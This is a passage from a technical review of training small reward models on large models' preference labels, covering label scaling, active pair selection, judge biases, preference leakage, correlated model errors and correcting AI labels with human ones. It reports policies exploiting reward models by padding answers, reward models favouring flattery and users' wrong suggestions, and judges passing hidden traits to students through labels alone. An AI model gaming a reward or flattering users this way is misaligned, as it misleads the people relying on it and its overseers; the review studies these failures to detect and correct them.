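The data clearly exclude the last two forms but barely distinguish the first two. A significance test found no difference between √log M and log M for this model. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. With noiseless labels, however, √log M predicted significantly better for the two larger models. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice between them therefore hardly affects how many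 labels a developer should generate within this range.

In the noisy runs, sampling changed 33.6% of the labels, but the trend persisted, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller models. It also persisted when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty, instead of using best-of-n.

The good fit does not show that the theory's explanation is right. In the theoretical model, an unlabelled answer can never bring a gain, yet all the test answers were new to the small models. Everything they achieved came from generalising across answers, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. The gold rewards were not normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined.

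The test also did not examine the part of the formula that describes how M and K jointly limit the gain, because it varied M and took the best n in each case. If the best n for the largest datasets was above 8,192 answers, which corresponds to about 8 nats, the measured peaks were too low. Every increase in M also added new prompts, so the results do not show what more labels on the same prompts would achieve.

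### What the extra labels are worth

Going from 600 to 300,000 labels is a 500-fold increase, but √log M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.40. The fitted curve also has a constant term, so the gold reward can rise by a different factor. The constant does not change what share of the rise comes from each range of labels. On the fitted curve, half of the rise comes by about 10,000 labels, and the last 150,000 contribute a tenth. At the prices in *AlpacaFarm*, those last 150,000 would cost $45,000 from crowdworkers or $900 from simulated labellers.

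The law also gives a rough estimate of how much the large model's lower price helps. At the same rates, $3,000 buys 10,000 human labels or 500,000 simulated ones. If the law held equally for both, the simulated labels would raise √log M by a factor of only 1.19. Having fifty times as many labels would therefore give a fairly small reduction in copying error, and the large model's imitation error could cancel that reduction.

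Other measures of progress follow different curves. *WorldPM* (2025) used about 15 million preference pairs derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. As the data grew, prediction loss fell as a power law on tests designed to mislead the model. On questions with definite answers, larger models improved on more tests, while a 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the hardest. Subjective questions showed no clear trend, which suggests that more data helps least where quality is a matter of taste. These results do not contradict the root-log law, because the losses measure how well a model predicts preferences, not how much a policy gains from optimisation.

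More data does not always help. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that performance after DPO did not rise steadily with more preference pairs, and so treats the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

### More prompts or more answers

A developer with a fixed number of labels can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that more varied prompts improved a reward model's best-of-n results more than additional answers to the same prompts did. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), supports the same choice for the answers a policy samples during training. Its error bound is lowest with one answer per prompt if every answer takes the same compute. In practice, a language model can reuse its processing of a prompt, so further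 answers to that prompt take less compute than the first.

A label can also compare answers to two different prompts. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), such comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases. However, a scoring model may make these comparisons poorly, because training on pairs of answers to the same prompt leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary.

### Choosing pairs by the small model's uncertainty

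The root-log law assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how many labels a developer can save by choosing pairs during training. Their labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and it supplied sampled rather than hard labels. The policy and the small reward model each had about 9 billion parameters and started from Google's Gemma model.

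The experiment compared four methods, each of which collected one label for each of up to 200,000 prompts. Offline training collected all the labels on the original policy's answers before training the reward model and then the policy. Periodic training retrained both models after every 25,600 labels and collected the next labels on the new policy's answers. Online training updated both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it drew 16 answers from the current policy and sent a random two to the labeller. The fourth method, information-directed exploration, worked the same way but used the reward model's uncertainty to choose the two answers.

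To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks to the reward model. The networks' predictions tended to differ where the labels so far had not settled which answer was better. The 16 answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, the method computes every network's probability that the first answer wins, then selects the pair with the highest variance in these probabilities.

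Variance measures how much the networks disagree, so two answers can be closely matched and still have low variance. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the model would learn little from the label. If half of them give it 90% and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the label is evidence about which half is right. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Of the pairs of answers to it, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest.

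Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this, without needing a lower learning rate, by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal for each answer. Before the addition, the signal is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one, minus one half. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the constant is 0.02, the signals change from +0.10 and −0.10 to +0.12 and −0.08.

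With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction comes from the whole method, including the frequent updates and the added constant. Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the reduction.

The paper's larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

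win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. According to these curves, offline training would need a billion labels to match exploration with a million. That is 5,000 times as many as the offline run used. The prediction is also sensitive to the fit. A saving of tenfold at 20,000 labels and 1,000-fold at a million implies that the number of offline labels needed grows as roughly the 2.2th power of the number used by exploration. If the power were 2, the saving at a million labels would be 500-fold.

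In both this study and the one by Aouad and colleagues, the model that supplied the labels was also used to judge the results, and neither study checked its main result against human judgements. The Gemini-based labeller was trained on human feedback, but no person compared the final policies' answers. A method that learned the labeller's mistakes more quickly would therefore have looked more efficient. The procedure would also be hard to carry out with human labellers, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and training has to wait for the labels in each one.

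### Uncertain pairs or clear differences

Uncertainty looks less useful in tests with other judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. It compared several ways of choosing two of the 30 answers, then trained a reward model and, using DPO, a policy on each set of labels, both with 8 billion parameters. The table shows improvements over the untrained base model, in percentage points, on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and on the average of four public tests for the policy.

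| How the pair is chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 2 points for reward models and 0.8 for policies as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than random choice for the reward model and worse for the policy. The last method in the table also uses uncertainty, but it selects a pair in which one answer might be much better than the other. The researchers suggest that such pairs give a clearer training signal than two answers of similar quality.

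The saving in labels was much smaller for reward models than for policies. With the better selection methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without such selection. These savings don't account for the computation needed to generate 30 answers to every prompt and use only two. The results may differ from DeepMind's partly because Melikidze and colleagues took answers from a fixed pool of models, while Asghari and colleagues took them from a policy that changed with every batch.

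*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with a policy that changed during training, and found no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. Each round of labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. The experiments trained policies with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. It did help a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose accuracy on general tests collapsed in some runs with random pairs. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and trained no separate reward model, so their result is weak evidence against the DeepMind approach.

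A simpler way to get clear differences is to draw N answers, have the large model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. If the losing answer comes from a separate random draw and many different answers are possible, the learned reward is approximately

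r = (N − 1) log u + constant

where u is the answer's rank, the share of the original policy's answers that are no better. For answers with ranks of 0.9 and 0.5, the learned gap is 0.59 with N = 2 and 8.8 with N = 16. The order of the answers stays correct but, as with ordinary hard labels, a developer would need to recalibrate the scores before using a KL penalty.

Larger gaps make each label more informative, but with a large N the small model sees almost no comparisons between two mediocre answers. With N = 2, both answers come from the worse half of the policy's output in a quarter of pairs. With N = 16, that happens once in 65,536 pairs, because all 16 answers would have to be in the worse half. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers takes most of the resources. Generation will often take most of the resources for a developer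 with a fast scoring model, who may do better to label ordinary pairs on more prompts.

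## Errors the small model inherits

Training the small model on more of the large model's labels makes it copy the large model more closely, including its mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern the small model can learn.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a large model disagrees with people on a random 20% of pairs, and everyone agrees which answer in each pair is better. The better answer then gets 80% of the labels, whatever the two answers look like. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. This gap understates how clearly people prefer the better answer, but it still favours that answer. A run of wrong labels can mislead the small model if it has only a few labels to learn from. With many labels on similar pairs, the mistakes average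 out, and the small model can agree with people more often than the large model does.

The better answer also still ranks higher when people disagree with one another, because reversing 20% of their judgements at random narrows the gap between two answers without changing which one is ahead.

The second large model errs whenever the worse answer is longer, and never otherwise. Since it disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the better answer must be the longer one in the other 80%. The large model therefore picks the longer answer every time, and the small model can reproduce all its labels just by measuring length. More labels only make the small model surer of this rule. If M labels all favour the longer answer, and the estimate includes one imaginary label in each direction to keep it finite, the gap is

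log((M + 1)/1) = log(M + 1)

This is 2.4 after 10 labels and 6.9 after 1,000.

| Large model's mistakes | Labels for the better answer when it is longer (80% of pairs) | Labels for the better answer when it is shorter (20% of pairs) | Small model's agreement with people, given enough labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Always favouring length | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The small model that learned the length rule still does well on ordinary pairs, because the original policy's longer answers are usually better. Optimising the policy against the small model removes this correlation, through the extremal Goodhart effect. If extra length improves only 30% of the policy's new answers, the small model's agreement with people falls to 30%. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem called causal Goodhart. Length and quality may be correlated only because informative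 answers are both longer and better, so padding an answer makes it longer without improving it. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Real large models are rarely this crude. One that judges quality well might still add 1 to the score of the longer answer. If people prefer the shorter answer by a score gap of 2, the large model still picks it. If they prefer it by only 0.5, the large model prefers the longer answer by 0.5, and a small model trained on enough soft or sampled labels will give the longer answer a 62% chance of winning. The mistakes then fall on close pairs, where they lower the overall agreement rate only slightly.

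### Preferences for length, position and style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same, so that they could separate a preference for that feature from a preference for good answers. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models and three prompted judges. The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs.

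The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The preference for lists was mostly not a mistake, because people usually shared it. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The prompted judges preferred the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

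The reward models had probably learned some of this from mild tendencies in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Across all five features, these tendencies had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and −0.12 with people's choices. A small model trained on such a reward model's labels would start from the exaggerated preference.

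The direction of a length preference varies between large models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of prompted judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words and two correct answers, one of about 171 words and one that a language model had padded to about 477.

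An older reward model chose the correct answer over the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was padded than when it was concise. Several newer ones did the opposite and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Having no length preference would also be the wrong target, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that human choices lean modestly but consistently towards longer answers.

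The small model cannot copy a judge's position bias directly, because it scores one answer at a time and has no information about which answer the judge saw first. The bias is still common among judges. Across 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 points (Qwen3 8B). In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was almost neutral.

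In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured the answer shown first on every criterion and in all five languages. When they rated overall quality, they picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 16.4% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 5.4%. If a developer randomises the order and asks the judge once per pair, position decides the verdict on those 21.8% of pairs, and half of those labels, or about 11% of the total, will be wrong. Because the order is random, collecting more labels can average these errors out.

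A judge that favours the first position on some items and the last on others can look neutral on average and still make many mistakes because of position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the rubric entries given to judges that score answers with a rubric. Even with the judge that showed the least bias overall, reordering the entries changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

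A preference for the judge's own style is more dangerous, because the small model can learn style from the text. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of evidence in the answer.

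Other studies found no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families on one dataset and found no effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in blind tests once they controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. Their judges assessed selections instead of written answers, which would have removed most clues from style. The disagreement suggests that developers have to measure self-preference for each judge and task.

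Reward models also respond to style. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical each answer was of one language model than of a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in reward rankings.

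### Preference leakage

A large model may overrate a student model that has picked up its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined this where the judge and the model that supplied the student's training data were the same model, where one descended from the other through training, and where both belonged to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. They measured the bias for each pair of large models, A and B:

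leakage score = ½ × [(W_A − M_A)/M_A + (W_B − M_B)/M_B]

W_A is the win rate that A gives its own student against B's student. M_A is the average of the win rates that A and B give to A's student. W_B and M_B are the same quantities for B's student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, the other judge gives that student 40%, so each student's average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

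With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. If both judges favour their own students equally, a score of 23.6% means that each gives its own student about 62% of the wins. Students based on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

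| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The bias was greatest for the smallest students in each family tested. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn common surface features, such as formatting. The bias was also greater on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics. It rose with the share of training data that came from the large model, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

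The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so their favouritism did not depend on explicitly identifying them. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so each student had a recognisable style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, paraphrasing the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting instead cut it to 9.8%.

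Most of these students were trained to imitate the large model's whole answers. In the version closest to training a reward model, the student wrote both answers in each pair and the large model only picked the winner. After DPO on those labels, the leakage score was 5.2%. Labels alone therefore seem to pass on much less of the large model's preferences than its written answers do. But DPO used a fixed set of pairs. A policy that keeps generating new answers and is trained to score well on a small reward model could move much further towards those preferences.

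A developer who uses the same large model for labelling and for the final evaluation cannot distinguish this effect from real improvement. The AlpacaEval results for *RM-Distiller* have this problem because GPT-4o did both. A judge from another model family helps only if its preferences differ from the labeller's. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favoured its own student, or that the two share the same preferences.

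### Shared origins and shared mistakes

Gao and colleagues named the correlation between reward models as a reason their result might not transfer. Their gold and small models all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. A small model from the same pretrained family already shares many of the large model's associations. If both have learned from similar text to connect a confident tone with correctness, the small model needs few labels to adopt the large model's preference for confident answers. People's choices can depend on things that neither model represents well, such as whether they have tried the advice and seen it fail.

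This would explain why a gold model might be easier to copy than people. A direct test would be to train the same small model separately on labels from people, from a large model in its own family and from a large model in another family, keeping the number of labels and the amount of noise equal. The small model's accuracy on new labels from each source would show which was easiest to copy.

There is better evidence that language models in general make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing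 an architecture added about 8 percentage points to this agreement, and coming from the same company added about 7. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

If a large model used as a judge has learned a false claim, it will tend to choose the answer that repeats the claim. A small model that has learned the same claim will easily copy that choice. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

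Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a measure related to Cohen's kappa. It defines chance agreement as how often two models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If the models agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is 0.28. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

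All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to the judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

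Goel and colleagues trained students on labels from other models and found that students gained less when the labeller made mistakes similar to their own. The relationship was weaker but still present after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student. Their labellers were smaller than the students, whereas here the labeller is larger. It is still plausible that a closely related labeller is both easier to copy and less useful to learn from.

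The study found correlations and did not establish causes. Like most of this evidence, it also relies on questions with definite answers. Models could agree closely on facts and still differ in the level of detail they score highest.

Combining several large models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

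### Traits unrelated to the answers

A large model may also pass on traits unrelated to the text it judges. In two papers from 2026, researchers gave a judge model a preference for a particular animal and had it assess text that never mentioned animals, such as lists of numbers. Training another model on the judge's verdicts made that model favour the same animal more.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's liking for an animal can pass to a student model through preference labels alone. They used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both judge and student, and the effect varied across the three animals they tried. They designed the labels to express the judge's liking instead of the quality of the text, so the signal was probably much stronger than in ordinary preference data.

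Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a student trained on a judge's scores. The students had only 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers established transfer statistically in 17 of the 46 valid settings, and the effects were small. In one example they give for scale, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. They also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some settings the student's own answers took on these traits.

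Neither paper trained a separate reward model between the judge and the policy. A small reward model might filter out a faint signal of this kind, or it might learn it. The experiments with small, closely related models are a reason to test for the effect, but they are little evidence of how often it occurs in products.

### Finding inherited errors

Testing the small model on the large model's labels cannot reveal inherited errors, because the labels contain the same errors. Detecting each kind of error requires a comparison with something that does not share it.

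| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The verdict changes when the answers swap places | Judge a sample of pairs in both orders |
| Preference for length or formatting | Agreement with people drops when they chose the shorter or plainer answer | Test on pairs matched for length, and on pairs where the longer answer lost |
| Preference for the judge's own style | The large model rates the optimised policy higher than other judges do | Use a labeller from another family |
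| Mistakes common to many models | Different labellers agree with one another but not with people | Have people audit agreements as well as disagreements |
| Unrelated traits | The policy's answers change on subjects absent from its training | Ask about those subjects, and compare with a policy trained on another family's labels |

A developer can use real human votes to test for length and formatting bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) built such a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. Controlled rewrites like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues isolate a single feature better, but they still need human votes, because people may have good reasons to like the feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts a bias only on pairs the judge originally got right, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate the result.

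Two methods have reduced unwanted preferences in reward models, although correcting one preference can create another. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version of an answer was labelled as worse, which reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal features that separated long correct answers from concise ones, and removed it before scoring. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

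The same technique could not remove a tendency to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Reducing this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing one preference can push optimisation towards another. It cites work in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

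A second labeller is less useful the more mistakes it shares with the first. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of 10,000 pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 3,200 pairs, which include 1,600 of the first labeller's 2,000 mistakes. If they are both wrong on 1,200 pairs, they disagree on 1,600, which include only 800 of the first labeller's mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident mistakes on difficult science questions, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

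People should therefore audit some of the pairs on which the labellers agree. In the second case, a random sample of 300 such pairs would contain about 43 shared mistakes. If length had no influence, the labellers would have picked the longer answer in roughly half of these mistakes, and the probability of their picking it in 30 or more would be less than 1%. Checking all 1,600 disagreements and these 300 agreements would cost about $570 at the crowdworker rate in *AlpacaFarm*. Auditors who share the large model's bias towards long answers will approve its mistakes, so they need enough time and knowledge to check the content of the answers, and should not see the model's choices first.

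## Where human labels are still needed

Auditing a large model's labels takes at most a few thousand human judgements. Having people also produce the training labels takes far more, so a developer needs to know what the same money would buy from a large model.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic training data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* They trained three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to give helpful answers and to summarise forum posts. The human data came from public datasets. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote each conversation or post and two answers to it, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the better answer by taking the majority of its 32 votes.

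They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, including the writing.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 1.27 million (not tested) |

Almost all of the money spent on the synthetic data went to the votes. Writing the helpfulness data cost about $16, and judging it cost $1,053. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so using one vote per pair would have changed about 8% of the labels and cut the price to about $0.0005 per pair.

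A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model judged each policy's answers against the preferred answers in the test data. At every budget up to $1,000, policies trained on synthetic data matched or beat those trained on human data. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending sometimes made the policies worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra pairs added little because one small model wrote them all and one judge labelled them.

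Gains from human data came more slowly but lasted longer. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, it didn't beat the best synthetic result for any model. Small human datasets could make a policy worse. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It was 42% with 6,000 pairs and 53% with 12,000.

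The researchers also tried spending 95% to 99% of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even with 99% spent on human data, they got more synthetic helpfulness pairs (12,700) than human ones (9,900). In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% for the best human data and 72% for the best synthetic data.

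### Limits of the budget comparison

The human price is a rough estimate because it comes from a red-teaming project. Crowdworkers there tried to provoke harmful replies, which probably takes longer than choosing between two answers. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. But crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* cost only $0.30 per comparison, so the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $3,000 at that rate. Synthetic data would probably still have an advantage at low budgets, since $400 would buy only about 1,300 human pairs. Prices also differ in *HRLAIF* (2024), where three annotators cost ¥6.3 for one pair and AI labelling cost ¥0.35 for a whole prompt.

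The datasets in this comparison also differed in their answers, not just their labels. Before preference training, each policy learned to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset. The synthetic answers came from a model that already followed instructions well, so a policy could improve by imitating them even if the judge's labels were poor. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people and a model label the same pairs.

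Banerjee and colleagues used DPO and did not train a reward model. A small reward model learns to score answers rather than write them, so it may benefit less from well-written examples, and its scores have to stay accurate as optimisation changes the policy. The study is therefore better evidence about which dataset to buy for training a policy than about whose labels make a better reward model.

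The evaluation is another weak point. Two authors checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, the margin of error on each rate is 11 to 14 points.

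The two authors also followed the same instructions as the judge, which for summaries put brevity and correct formatting ahead of content. Policies trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average and those trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92, so the instructions may have favoured the synthetic data. Readers who picked the summary they found more useful might have ranked the policies differently.

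Developers should be cautious about human data as well. Training on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, left all three models worse at helpfulness than before. Popular comments can be funny or early without being helpful. The best human source was HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

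When a developer pools both kinds of label, the large model's mistakes count as much as people's judgements. An alternative is to use a few human labels to estimate the large model's bias and then subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this by changing the training loss:

corrected loss = A − B

A is the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs. B is the average difference between the loss with the AI label and the loss with the human label, on pairs that have both labels. If the two labels match, the difference is zero, so only disagreements contribute to B.

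Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and the large model picks the long answer 62% of the time. People and the large model each label another 500 such pairs. The large model picks the long answer in 315 of them (63%) and people pick it in 285 (57%). The estimated bias is 6 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 62 − 6 = 56%. A small model that could measure only length would learn a score gap of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, in favour of long answers from the uncorrected labels, and a gap of 0.24 with the corrected loss.

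The gain in precision depends on how often the human and AI labels disagree. If they differ on 50 of the 500 pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the large model would take about 1,100 human labels. If they differ on 125 pairs, with the same 6-point bias, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the 10,000 AI labels do not improve precision.

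On a pair where the labels disagree, the correction adds to the loss the score of the large model's choice minus the score of people's choice. This also creates a risk, because training can lower the term without limit by scoring people's choice ever higher than the large model's. The theory rules this out by assuming rewards are bounded, but in practice a large network that can memorise 500 pairs may need a cap on its scores or fewer passes over the data.

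### What the correction assumes and guarantees

If the human-labelled pairs do not resemble the AI-labelled ones, the developer has to reweight them. For example, if each answer in a human-labelled pair is twice as likely to occur in the AI-labelled data as in the human-labelled data, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of answer that are missing from the human-labelled data. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it does not correct labellers' mistakes.

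Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy's average reward falls short of the best possible policy's:

shortfall ≤ C × (√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × weight error)

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. v is the complexity of the set of possible policies, and C is a constant that grows as the KL penalty gets weaker. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the set of policies includes the best one.

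Adding AI labels shrinks only the term with N. If ν is 0.1, the term with n is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no AI labels. That factor of ten overstates the practical benefit, because the formula leaves out constants. In the length example, a 10% disagreement rate made 500 human labels worth about 1,100, not 5,000.

A companion method called DIPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the original policy's. Its guarantee depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the AI preferences, so it can tolerate a moderate error in one if the other is small. But the proof that DIPO makes the best possible use of the data assumes that the large model's preferences approach people's as the data grows, and they would not if the model had a lasting bias.

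DIPO must also reweight the human labels as the policy changes. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, a typical answer from the optimised policy is about 400 times as likely as under the original policy. A handful of the old human labels would then carry most of the weight, so the developer would need new human labels on the optimised policy's answers.

### Tests of the correction

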